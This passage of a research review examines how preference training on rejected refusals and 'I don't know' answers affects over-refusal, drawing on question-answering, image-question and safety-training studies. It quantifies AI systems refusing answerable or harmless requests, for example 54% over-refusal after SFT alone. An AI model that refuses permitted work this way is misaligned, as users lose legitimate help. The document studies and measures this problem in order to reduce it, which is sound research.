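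The share of pairs with a rejected refusal matters more in practice because training usually stops well before the optimum. If only these pairs affect the gap between answering and refusing, their share sets how fast the gap widens. A dataset with 1% of such pairs needs about twenty times as many passes as one with 20% to widen the gap by the same amount. A handful of rejected refusals may therefore do almost nothing in a single pass, even though their presence determines the eventual optimum.

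The presence of refusals among the rejected answers also matters separately for each wording, so the rejected refusals should be ones that the model actually writes. Most datasets have only one pair per prompt, so the shares of refusals among chosen and rejected answers are meaningful only when the model treats many prompts alike. If it also treats harmful and harmless prompts alike, training on harmful prompts carries over to harmless ones, and the number of chosen refusals minus the number of rejected ones matters again.

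### Why general benchmarks do not settle the question

These studies all measured mainly general answer quality, with tests of conversation, instruction following, knowledge or maths. Such tests can miss a large change in over-refusal. If a model with an AlpacaEval 2 score of 36.5% goes from refusing 2% of the questions to refusing 6%, its score falls by only about 1.5 points, assuming that refusals always lose and the other answers stay the same. Pan and colleagues called a gain of up to 1.4 points from changing the rejected responses minimal. That is true for general quality, but a difference of that size could hide a threefold change in over-refusal.

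The benchmarks also contain few harmless prompts that sound alarming, which are the ones models most often over-refuse. A model could refuse most questions about killing a Linux process with no noticeable effect on its maths score.

Another obstacle is that Pan and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues sorted responses into quality tiers by reward score, which can put a refusal in the same tier as a rambling or incorrect answer. Moving between tiers may have changed the number of refusals, the severity of the errors and the style all at once. Their results are good evidence that improving the chosen answers raises general quality, but they cannot show what happens when a refusal replaces a wrong answer of similar quality. Experiments on question answering come closer to showing this because they label refusals, although one of these experiments varies only the chosen side.

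## "I don't know" as the rejected answer

In question answering, researchers often know which refusals are mistakes because they first check whether the model can answer each question. If it can, they build a preference pair with the correct answer as the chosen response and "I don't know" as the rejected one. If it can't, they use "I don't know" as the chosen response and a wrong answer as the rejected one. Experiments with such pairs come closest to directly testing how rejected refusals affect over-refusal, although most also change something else.

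### Early recipes

Two papers from early 2024 established this approach. In one of them, *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) called their version reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. They sampled several answers to each question to estimate whether the language model could answer it. They then trained a reward model to score correct answers higher on questions the language model could answer and refusals higher on the rest, and used those scores to train the language model. This made the model more reliable on mathematical questions, by a measure that credits both correct answers and warranted refusals.

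Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted general-knowledge questions by whether each model knew the answer, then compared SFT with several kinds of preference training, including DPO. After training, the models declined most of the questions they didn't know. SFT also made them decline questions they could have answered, and preference training reduced this.

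Neither result isolates the effect of the rejected IDK responses, because preference training also adds rejected wrong answers and uses a different loss from SFT. Later experiments come closer by removing parts of the training recipe one at a time.

### Memory, documents and four kinds of question

A system that retrieves documents can answer from them or from the model's memory. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) sorted questions into four "knowledge quadrants" by whether each source could supply the answer. To test memory, they sampled ten answers to each question without documents. To test the documents, they had GPT-4o judge whether the three retrieved passages contained or directly implied the correct answer. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on a sample of 100.

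| Where the answer can be found | Chosen response | Rejected responses | Share of test questions (Llama-2-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and documents | Correct answer | IDK response | 15.5% |
| Memory only | Correct answer | Wrong answer given with the documents; IDK response | 7.2% |
| Documents only | Correct answer | Wrong answers given with and without the documents; IDK response | 43.6% |
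| Neither | IDK response | Wrong answers given with and without the documents; correct answer | 33.6% |

In the last group, Sun and colleagues reject even the correct answer, arguing that giving it without evidence could encourage speculation. But the model may be able to answer some of these questions, because an answer counted as remembered only if all ten samples were correct. A model that is right nine times out of ten fails that test 65% of the time. If the documents don't help either, training then favors "I don't know" over an answer the model would usually get right.

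Every IDK response in the data uses the same two-sentence template, whether it is chosen or rejected. The IDK ratio sets the share of training samples that come from the last group, and it was 0.7 in the experiments on dataset size and loss weights. If each sample is one pair, chosen IDK responses outnumber rejected ones by more than two to one at that ratio, so by the net-count rule the dataset should initially push the model towards refusing.

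The training combined a DPO loss, an SFT loss on the chosen response, and a loss for predicting which of the four groups a question belongs to.

### Removing one part at a time

Sun and colleagues tested each part of the method on a Llama-2-7B model that other researchers had already fine-tuned to cope with irrelevant documents. They report abstain recall and abstain precision, from which one can work out the over-refusal rate. The number of unwarranted abstentions per unanswerable question is

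$$\text{abstain recall}\times\left(\frac{1}{\text{abstain precision}}-1\right).$$

For the full method, this is 0.65 × (1/0.617 − 1), or 0.40. To turn it into an over-refusal rate, one also needs the share of test questions that were answerable. The original Llama-2-7B never abstained, and it got 42.2% of all questions and 64.1% of the answerable ones right, so about 66% of the questions must have been answerable. That leaves 0.52 unanswerable questions for each answerable one, and an over-refusal rate of 0.40 × 0.52, or 21%. The last two columns of this table give the results of the same calculation for each version:

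| Training | Answerable questions answered correctly | Abstain recall | Unwarranted abstentions per unanswerable question | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.2% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Full method | 63.7% | 65.0% | 0.40 | 21% |
| Without the DPO loss | 38.8% | 78.6% | 1.04 | 54% |
| Without the SFT loss | 54.6% | 3.5% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Without memory-and-documents questions | 54.6% | 61.5% | 0.53 | 27% |
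| Without memory-only questions | 53.4% | 77.7% | 0.62 | 32% |
| Without documents-only questions | 58.5% | 58.7% | 0.45 | 23% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 73.3% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Without wrong answers among the rejected | 68.5% | 38.5% | 0.09 | 5% |

The starting model never abstained, so training created all of the over-refusal in the table. The over-refusal came from the unanswerable questions, where the IDK response was the chosen one. When Sun and colleagues left those questions out, the trained model never abstained. Rejecting IDK responses on the other questions could therefore only limit the over-refusal caused by choosing them on the unanswerable ones. The full method also increased over-refusal in two other models. By the same calculation, the rate rose from zero to 12% for Llama-2-13B and from about 2% to 17% for Llama-3-8B.

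Rejected responses as a whole seem to reduce over-refusal considerably. Without the DPO loss, the model had no rejected responses to learn from, and it refused 54% of answerable questions. A separate run with SFT alone gave 56%. Adding the DPO loss reduced over-refusal to 21%, while abstain recall fell only from 79% to 65%, so most of the refusals that disappeared were unwarranted. However, the DPO loss introduces rejected wrong answers and rejected IDK responses together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

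The last row suggests that the rejected IDK responses reduced over-refusal. With both kinds of wrong answer removed, every rejected response to an answerable question was an IDK response, and over-refusal fell to 5%. Removing only one kind brought it to 10% or 13%. However, Sun and colleagues had also used wrong answers as the rejected responses to unanswerable questions. Removing them took away two of the three kinds of pair that favour an IDK response, which could make all refusals less common. Abstain recall did fall sharply, to 38.5%, and the share of all questions handled correctly fell from 64.1% to 58.2%.

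### Why DPO alone produced few refusals

Without the SFT loss, the model abstained on only 3.5% of unanswerable questions, although the pairs still favoured IDK responses to them. It also answered fewer questions correctly than before training. The low abstention rate is compatible with the net-count rule, which describes the change in the refusal's logit. The starting model almost never wrote the template, so refusals could stay rare even if their logit rose. For example, raising the log-probability of a one-in-a-billion response by 10 multiplies its probability by about 22,000, to only 0.002%.

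Sun and colleagues added the SFT loss because they saw that DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected responses instead of raising that of the chosen ones. The lost probability may have gone to other wrong answers, which would explain the drop in correct ones. This implies that a rejected IDK response does little to reduce over-refusal until the model has started to write such responses.

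### Which questions need a rejected refusal

Leaving out a group of answerable questions removes both correct chosen answers and rejected IDK responses, so those rows of the table can't separate the effects of the two. Leaving memory-only questions out of training raised over-refusal the most, from 21% to 32%, even though they were the rarest in the test set. Leaving out documents-only questions, the most common group, raised it only to 23%.

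The likely reason is that memory-only questions closely resemble unanswerable ones, since the documents contain the answer to neither. A model trained without memory-only questions can learn to refuse whenever the documents are unhelpful. The model trained without them answered 48% of memory-only questions correctly, down from 69%, which fits this explanation. Pairs that prefer an answer to a refusal seem most valuable on questions that look like the ones the model should refuse, as the work on harmless prompts with alarming words also suggested.

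Sun and colleagues also tried labelling questions by their documents alone, much as Song and colleagues did for Trust-Align, which made IDK the chosen response on memory-only questions. Over-refusal was 33%, compared with 32% when they left those questions out. Apparently, the model had already learned to refuse many of them from the unanswerable questions, so training it to refuse them directly made little difference. Labelling by memory alone was worse, at 38%, because it made IDK the chosen response even when the documents contained the answer.

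Whether some of these refusals are mistakes depends on how the task is defined. Song and colleagues would count refusing a question that the model can answer only from memory as correct. A developer who wants the model to fall back on its memory needs preference pairs where the rejected answer to such a question is a refusal.

Over-refusal also occurred on a new kind of question when Sun and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. A model trained on the three original datasets, which mostly contain simpler questions, answered 30% of the answerable HotpotQA questions correctly and had a calculated over-refusal rate of 43%. A model trained on HotpotQA itself answered 52% correctly and had an over-refusal rate of 14%. Both abstained on more than 70% of the unanswerable questions. Training on simpler questions had taught the model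 to abstain but not to recognise which harder questions it could answer. However, the model trained on HotpotQA had more relevant examples of every kind, so the rejected IDK responses alone can't explain its advantage.

### How far the ablations go

No run removes only the rejected IDK responses while keeping every question and every chosen response. To do this, Sun and colleagues would have needed to supply wrong answers for questions answerable from both sources, because the IDK response was the only rejected one for these questions. The ablations therefore support the usefulness of rejected IDK responses only indirectly. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points, such as 21% against 23%, may be noise.

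The experiment on the IDK ratio has a similar problem. Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.7 improved abstention overall, as measured by the F1 score, but steadily lowered the share of correct answers on memory-only and documents-only questions. The dataset always had 5,000 samples, so each extra sample with a chosen IDK response replaced one that could have had a rejected IDK response. Either change could have made the model refuse more.

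Sun and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, giving the SFT model three worked examples in its prompt, one of an abstention and two of correct answers. Its calculated over-refusal rate fell from 56% to 16%, lower than the full method's 21%. It answered 63.1% of answerable questions correctly, against 63.7% for the full method, but abstained on only 53% of unanswerable ones, against 65%. Much of the over-refusal that SFT caused may therefore have been a general readiness to refuse, which a prompt can change, rather than an inability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

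### Questions about images

In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier experiment on questions about images, using LLaVA-1.5, a family of open models that take images and text. They sampled several answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as an estimate of the model's confidence. They counted questions with a confidence of roughly 0.8 or more as known and those with 0.2 or less as unknown. They also added unanswerable questions, some made by matching a question with the wrong picture and others written by GPT-4o.

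About half of the preference data concerned known questions, with the correct answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the rejected one. For unknown and unanswerable questions, the preferred response was a refusal and the rejected one was a wrong answer. Each question in between yielded two pairs that rejected a wrong answer, one in favor of the correct answer and the other in favor of a refusal. All of the refusals came from a list of about two dozen sentences that start with "Sorry", so even differently worded refusals shared an opening token.

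Wang and colleagues first used SFT on 11,000 examples, about a quarter of them refusals, and then ran preference training on the resulting model with about 24,000 pairs. Comparing the two stages therefore shows what preference training did to a model that had already learned to refuse. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version on four benchmarks outside the training data:

| Benchmark | Original model: correct | After SFT: correct | After SFT: refused | After preference training: correct | After preference training: refused |
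|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA (common knowledge) | 78.6% | 55.5% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 17.6% |
| GQA (visual reasoning) | 59.7% | 50.5% | 23.9% | 60.4% | 13.0% |
| MMBench (general ability) | 62.8% | 46.4% | 39.1% | 58.4% | 18.1% |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.7% | 15.2% | 69.7% | 19.7% | 56.7% |

The original model refused none of these questions. SFT produced an average refusal rate of 42%, and preference training reduced it to 26%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the average fell from 35% to 21%. Not all of these refusals are over-refusals, because the original model would have answered some of the questions wrongly, so the loss of correct answers is a better measure of over-refusal. On A-OKVQA, SFT lowered accuracy by 23 points, while the preference-trained model was 6 points below the original.

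Preference training also removed some warranted refusals, but fewer. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 75–81% after SFT to 68–71%. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the models were asked which vehicle in a picture holds the most people. The original model chose a blue car, the SFT model said it didn't know, and the preference-trained model correctly chose the train. Refusing was better than the original mistake, but the model evidently could find the answer.

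As with the early recipes, the improvement can't be attributed to the rejected refusals alone, because preference training also added rejected wrong answers and new examples of correct ones. The improvement is still large enough to show that preference training can largely reverse over-refusal caused by SFT on IDK responses, except perhaps on difficult material such as MMMU.

### When only the chosen answer changes

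For the uncertain questions, Wang and colleagues also compared different chosen responses while always rejecting a wrong answer. This doesn't vary the share of refusals among the rejected responses, but it indicates how much the chosen side contributes. The figures are averages over the same four benchmarks:

| Chosen response on uncertain questions | 7B: refused | 7B: correct | 13B: refused | 13B: correct |
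|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 29.5% | 50.3% | 24.1% | 52.7% |
| Correct answer | 18.6% | 55.1% | 16.5% | 56.4% |
| Both, with equal weight | 20.4% | 52.9% | 20.8% | 55.2% |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 26.4% | 52.7% | 21.5% | 55.5% |

Training the 7-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers to refusals lowered its refusal rate by 10.8 points. Its accuracy rose by only 4.8 points, so its rate of wrong answers must have risen by about 6 points. More than half of the refusals that disappeared had probably prevented wrong answers, so counting only refusals would overstate how much the training helped.

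All four versions used refusals as the rejected answers on known questions. If the first three runs started from the SFT model, as the confidence-weighted run did, the refusal rate fell from 42% to 29.5% even in the version that used refusals as the chosen answers on uncertain questions. In that case, the pairs on known questions affected the refusal rate more than the chosen refusals did.

The weighted version uses the confidence $c$ to decide how much each pair counts. The pair that prefers the correct answer has weight $c$, and the pair that prefers the refusal has weight $1-c$. In the simple case with three possible responses, the first training step raises the correct answer's logit in proportion to $c$, raises the refusal's in proportion to $1-c$, and lowers the wrong answer's in proportion to 1. The correct answer gains on the refusal by

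$$c-(1-c)=2c-1.$$

This difference is positive if the model is right more than half the time. It also matches the scoring that Wang and colleagues use, which draws on the work of Xu and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, so attempting the question earns $2c-1$ points on average. The training therefore pushes the model towards answering exactly when an attempt scores higher on average than a refusal.

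On the smaller model, weighting raised refusals by 6 points compared with equal weights and left accuracy almost unchanged, so nearly all of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers. Two models can therefore differ noticeably in how often they refuse without differing much in over-refusal. On the larger model, weighting made little difference.

The most useful additional run for studying rejected refusals would have kept the correct answer as the chosen response on uncertain questions but used a refusal, instead of a wrong answer, as the rejected response. The three-response arithmetic suggests that this would make refusals even rarer, but that wrong answers might become more common because the pairs would no longer directly lower their probability.

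### Training on questions that should be refused

Recent results from multimodal models show how much DPO's effect can vary. These results are based on questions from *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which collects 12,158 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying image. Some have a false premise, such as asking about a blizzard in a picture with no snow, while others are vague or need outside information. Zhu, Duan and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models tried to answer it. The 28 models they tested refused 21.3% of the questions on average.

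About a third of the questions ask for a subjective or philosophical judgement, such as whether a scene "evokes a sense of the interconnectedness of all living beings". The benchmark counts a refusal as the correct response to these questions, but many users would be happy with a thoughtful opinion. A model trained to decline such questions could reasonably be described as over-refusing.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three open models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 other questions from the benchmark. They compared SFT and DPO with two more methods. ORPO combines an SFT loss with a preference loss, while SimPO is a preference loss without a reference model. The table gives the share of questions each model refused without any instruction about refusing:

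| Model | Before training | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

DPO raised the refusal rate by 54 points in Qwen but by less than 5 in the larger InternVL model. The smaller InternVL model started with the lowest refusal rate and changed more than the larger one, so the starting rate doesn't explain the difference. The two methods that include an SFT loss were much more consistent. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that their model rarely abstained after DPO without SFT, although Qwen is a clear exception.

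The varying effect of DPO is little help in working out what rejected IDK responses do. Suresh and colleagues break down half of the training examples by category, and 4,958 of those 5,000 belong to the benchmark's four types of unanswerable question. At most 42 examples in that half could therefore have a correct answer chosen over a refusal on an answerable question. In most of the data, the chosen response would probably be a refusal and the rejected one an attempted answer, but a poorly explained refusal could also have been rejected in favour of a better one. The refusal rates don't distinguish between these possibilities, so they are not evidence that rejecting refusals makes models refuse more.

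After DPO, 24% of Qwen's responses mixed refusal language with an attempt to answer. The judge model put each of these in the category it rated as primary. Excluding them didn't change the main pattern.

To check for over-refusal, Suresh and colleagues asked each model to explain what was in 176 images, and no trained version refused. They also measured accuracy on 650 MMMU questions, where every change was small enough to be noise. Both results are reassuring, but a request to describe a picture is easy to distinguish from a question with a false premise. The study did not include answerable questions worded like the unanswerable ones, and those are the questions a trained model would be most likely to wrongly refuse.

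The stable MMMU scores contrast with earlier results from Wang and colleagues, whose smaller SFT model lost more than half of its correct answers on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues used older models and trained them to refuse ordinary questions they tended to get wrong. Suresh and colleagues trained mainly on questions whose answers weren't in the image. A hard exam question is much more similar to an ordinary question the model gets wrong than to a question about a nonexistent blizzard, so refusals learned on ordinary questions were more likely to spread to the exam.

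## Safety refusals as the rejected answer

In safety training, the refusal is usually the chosen response and a harmful answer the rejected one. By the net-count rule, a dataset containing only such pairs is likely to cause over-refusal on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Developers can counter this by adding pairs for such harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one.

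Over-refusal after safety training with DPO was still a problem in 2026. *Suan* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, reports "catastrophic over-refusal" in models trained with DPO and with SafeDPO, a variant for safety training. Models trained with either method treated a request for the steps to create "a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes" as harmful. *CompassDPO* (2026) compared several safety-training methods on the hard prompts in OR-Bench and found high over-refusal with all of them. Its own method led to more over-refusal than plain DPO. Both papers compare training methods, so neither provides evidence on the counterweight.

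### One contrast example to ten refusals

CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman and colleagues released in 2024, includes an early set of preference examples in which a refusal is the rejected answer. Most of the dataset is about 10,000 examples of requests that a model should decline. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, have no definite answer, ask for something the system can't do, or treat the model as a person. The preference examples form a contrast set of about 1,000, with prompts that resemble these requests but should be answered.

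Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, tested the effect of the contrast set, but they used it for SFT, so the training included no rejected responses. They trained Llama-3-8B on general conversations from a dataset called UltraChat, then repeated the training with the refusals added, and again with both the refusals and the contrast examples:

| Training data | Harmless contrast prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
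|---|---|---|
| General conversations | 1.3% | 55.2% |
| With 10,000 refusals | 31.8% | 99.2% |
| With 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples | 18.2% | 99.2% |

Training on one contrast example for every ten refusals cut refusals of harmless prompts by over 40%, without reducing refusals of unsafe ones. The number of harmless prompts refused fell from about 121 to 69 out of 379, too large a drop to be sampling noise. However, the model got worse at refusing incomplete requests, with its refusal rate falling from 92.4% to 86.6%.

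Jain and colleagues also tried equal numbers of refusals and contrast examples, about 2,000 of each. The refusals were for questions about events after the model's training data ended, or questions with vague dates such as "this year". Training on these refusals without contrast examples raised the refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions from about zero to 15%. The rate did not rise when the researchers added the contrast examples, which were questions about clearly dated past events, with answers. Helpful answers can therefore prevent a good deal of over-refusal even when there are no refusals among the rejected answers.

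### Rejecting the model's own refusals

In *POROver*, Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2025) used the model's own refusals of harmless prompts as the rejected responses. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on 20,000 general instructions and 20,000 toxic ones, with responses from GPT-4o. They then gave the model harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound toxic, and kept the prompts it refused. To get the chosen responses, they had GPT-4o write eight replies to each prompt, discarded any refusals, and took the reply that a reward model rated most helpful.

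The preference data also included pairs on toxic prompts, with both responses written by GPT-4o. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, scored eight responses to each prompt. The safest became the chosen response and the least safe became the rejected one. A prompt qualified only if at least one response scored below a threshold $\tau$ and another scored above $1-\tau$. Raising $\tau$ admits more of the toxic prompts, including ones where the two responses differ less in safety.

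The table gives results for three stages of Llama-3.1-8B. In the last column, a response counts as safe if it contains no disallowed content, whether or not it is a refusal.

| Training | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Safe responses to toxic OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 8.0% | 5.2% | 91.6% |
| SFT with toxic instructions added | 42.4% | 10.8% | 98.6% |
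| DPO after that | 17.9% | 9.2% | 97.9% |

On OR-Bench, DPO reversed about 70% of the over-refusal that came with the toxic instructions but only a tenth of the safety they had added, or about five prompts out of 655. General answer quality did not change, and four other models with 3 to 11 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

The large gain is on prompts from the same source as the training pairs, although Karaman and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training data. On XSTest, which people wrote by hand, the improvement was only four prompts out of 250. The model already complied with most of XSTest and had little room to improve, so the evidence for a benefit on unfamiliar prompts is weaker.

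The threshold experiments show why the toxic pairs were included. At $\tau=0$, which excludes them all, safety fell significantly and the share of harmless prompts the model answered rose only slightly. At $\tau=0.5$, the loosest setting, the model stayed safe but kept refusing too many harmless prompts. The net-count rule would predict the result at $\tau=0.5$, since more toxic pairs should mean more chosen refusals. The result at $\tau=0$ fits the rule less well, because removing chosen refusals should have reduced over-refusal further. Perhaps the pairs on harmless prompts had already removed most of the refusals they could, so the toxic pairs mainly affected how the model responded to toxic prompts.

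### How large the EVOREFUSE reductions are

*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for generating harmless prompts that models are especially likely to refuse. The algorithm has GPT-4o rewrite an instruction to sound more alarming, for example by adding violent words or an imaginary scenario, and discards rewrites that GPT-4o judges unsafe. It favours the versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is most likely to refuse with confidence, combines parts of the best ones, and repeats the process. One prompt of this general kind is a request for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavour at a party".

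The training set has 3,000 prompts, and GPT-4o wrote both a helpful answer and a refusal for each. Wu and colleagues combined it with TRIDENT-Core, a safety dataset, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. SFT trained the model on the helpful answers, while DPO used them as the chosen responses and the refusals as the rejected ones. For comparison, they ran SFT with harmless prompts from existing collections, including PHTest.

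They tested each model on three sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones, counting refusals both by their opening phrases and with a classifier. Each figure here is the average of six rates:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.2% | 81.8% |
| SFT, TRIDENT-Core alone | 65.3% | 93.7% |
| SFT, with PHTest prompts | 20.7% | 89.8% |
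| SFT, with EVOREFUSE prompts | 14.5% | 89.8% |
| DPO, with EVOREFUSE prompts | 11.2% | 85.5% |

Wu and colleagues report that over-refusal was 29.85% lower with SFT and 45.96% lower with DPO than in the model trained with PHTest prompts, the best of the competing datasets. These relative reductions match those calculated from the averages in the table, and amount to 6.2 and 9.5 percentage points. Compared with the starting model, over-refusal fell by 52% with SFT and 63% with DPO.

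The paper reports smaller reductions, 14.31% and 40.04%, when a system prompt told the models to decline unsafe instructions. These figures are averages of six separate percentage reductions, relative to a model trained with OR-Bench prompts. Calculated from the average rates, as the earlier figures were, the reductions are 12% and 30%. The system prompt therefore weakened the effect of DPO by more than the drop from 45.96% to 40.04% suggests.

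One of the three harmless test sets came from the same algorithm as the training prompts, and it strongly affects the averages. Refusals also fell on the other two, XSTest and SGTest, but there were far fewer to begin with. The starting model refused 10% to 15% of prompts on these sets, the SFT model 6% to 9%, and the DPO model 1% to 6%.

### Whether the rejected refusals did the work

Most of the reduction in over-refusal in *EVOREFUSE* came without using refusals as rejected answers. Adding the helpful answers to SFT lowered the average over-refusal rate from 65.3% to 14.5%, and using DPO instead lowered it by only another 3.3 points. This comparison is slightly biased against DPO, since SFT had left fewer refusals to remove.

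Even the 3.3 points depend on how one counts refusals. By the classifier alone, the average difference between SFT and DPO on harmless prompts is 2.3 points. On SGTest, the share of responses with a typical refusal opening fell from 8% after SFT to 1% after DPO, while the share classified as refusals fell from 9% to 6%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share with such openings fell from 96% to 89%, while the share classified as refusals fell from 96% to 95%. DPO seems to have made these openings rarer without removing all the refusals that used them.

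DPO also produced fewer refusals of harmful prompts than SFT did. Based on the averages in the table, the log-odds of refusing (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing) were 0.3 lower with DPO than with SFT on harmless prompts and 0.4 lower on harmful ones. With the safety system prompt, the differences were 0.30 and 0.26. These averages are a rough guide because the benchmarks differ so much, but a general drop in readiness to refuse would produce much the same pattern. I see little evidence here that DPO taught the model to separate harmless prompts from harmful ones any better than SFT did.

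The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the rejected refusals. Unlike the SFT loss, DPO measures change against a reference model, and Wu and colleagues used half the learning rate for DPO that they used for SFT. DPO also needs a rejected response for every harmful prompt in the safety data. Any of these differences could have changed how often the model refused.

*POROver* doesn't separate the two effects either, because its DPO step added the chosen answers and the rejected refusals together. Its SFT runs do show that chosen answers alone can have a large effect. A model trained on 2,000 safe responses from the older GPT-3.5 refused 88.9% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, while one trained on 20,000 responses from GPT-4o refused 42.4% and was about as safe. GPT-4o's responses to toxic prompts were longer and more complex, which may have helped, as the work on stock refusal phrases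 would suggest.

Training on helpful answers is not always enough to prevent over-refusal. When Lu and colleagues added 250 harmless XSTest prompts to their SFT data, the three trained models still refused between 16% and 26% of those same prompts, compared with between 21% and 34% without the added data. Lu and colleagues counted refusals with a phrase filter, so some may have been hedged answers, and the 250 examples were a small part of a dataset of about 21,000. Still, preference pairs that reject the refusal might work better on prompts that models keep refusing after SFT.

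Zbib and colleagues found little effect when they changed only the rejected answers in their benign pairs. They took the benign prompts from a general collection, so most were probably unlike the harmful prompts in the same training data. Karaman and colleagues used only prompts that the model had refused, together with its own refusals. Rejected refusals may help much more under those conditions, but no known experiment has changed only the rejected answers on such prompts.

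### The cost on harmful prompts

Making refusals less likely can also reduce the ones that should stay. Jain and colleagues trained a model to write a special token before each refusal, then blocked that token when the model responded. This indiscriminate change cut refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 16.4% to 5.6%, but it also cut refusals of unsafe ones from 90.5% to 63.5%.

The preference-trained models did better. In *POROver*, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by 24.5 points and safety by 0.7. The results at $\tau=0$ suggest that much of this selectivity came from the toxic pairs. With EVOREFUSE, the DPO model's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 4.3 points lower than the SFT model's. As measured by the classifier, nearly all of this drop was on JailbreakV, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training, where the refusal rate was 74% after SFT and 67% after DPO. However,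 the DPO model still refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than the starting model.

When refusals of harmful prompts fall, harmful answers don't rise by the same amount, because some responses that don't refuse are still harmless. Zbib and colleagues had people examine 300 responses. Of these, 44 were responses to harmful prompts that failed to refuse effectively, but only 25 of the 44 were harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused replies or safe alternatives. If the same proportion held for the EVOREFUSE models, the 4.3-point drop in refusals would mean about 2.4 points more harmful answers. The safety score in *POROver* avoids this problem because it counts disallowed content, so its figures are not directly comparable with refusal rates.

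Some of the harm may come from prompts that are not actually harmless. Annotators rated 93% of the EVOREFUSE test prompts as safe, 5% as debatable and 2% as unsafe. If the 3,000 training prompts are similar, about 60 pairs train the model to prefer answering an unsafe request. Checking the prompts by hand would remove this source of harm while keeping the pairs that counter over-refusal.

### The missing control

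The two-copy comparison proposed earlier, which changes only the rejected responses, could be run on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. One copy of the model would train on pairs where the rejected response is a refusal. The other would train on pairs where it is a safe answer that attempts the task but is vague or incomplete. Both copies should train on the same pairs for harmful prompts. A third copy, trained with SFT on only the chosen responses, would show how much those responses affect over-refusal by themselves.

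The three-response arithmetic predicts that both DPO copies would refuse less than the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model refuses a harmless prompt with probability 0.80, answers it well with probability 0.15 and answers it poorly with probability 0.05. Raising the good answer's logit by 1 and lowering the rejected response's logit by 1 reduces the probability of refusal to 0.39 if the refusal is the rejected response, and to 0.65 if the poor answer is. Comparing the first copy only with the untrained model would mean attributing the whole fall of 0.41 to rejecting the refusal, although training on the pair without a refusal also produces a fall of 0.15.

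The procedure in *POROver* already produces much of the material needed. GPT-4o writes eight replies to each harmless prompt, and the least helpful reply that isn't a refusal could serve as the poor answer. But the two copies would then also differ in the source of their rejected replies, since the refusals would come from the model itself and the poor answers from GPT-4o. Another copy that rejects refusals written by GPT-4o would show whether the source matters. Refusals are also usually shorter than answers, so the researcher should match their lengths as closely as possible.

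The copies may also differ in how often they refuse harmful prompts. If the test included only harmless prompts, a copy that refuses fewer prompts of every kind would appear to have solved over-refusal. Saving each copy at several points in training would let the researcher compare over-refusal between copies at the same rate of correct refusals. Each copy would also need several training runs with different random seeds, because a gap as large as the one between the two Llama runs by Zbib and colleagues could hide any plausible effect of the rejected responses.
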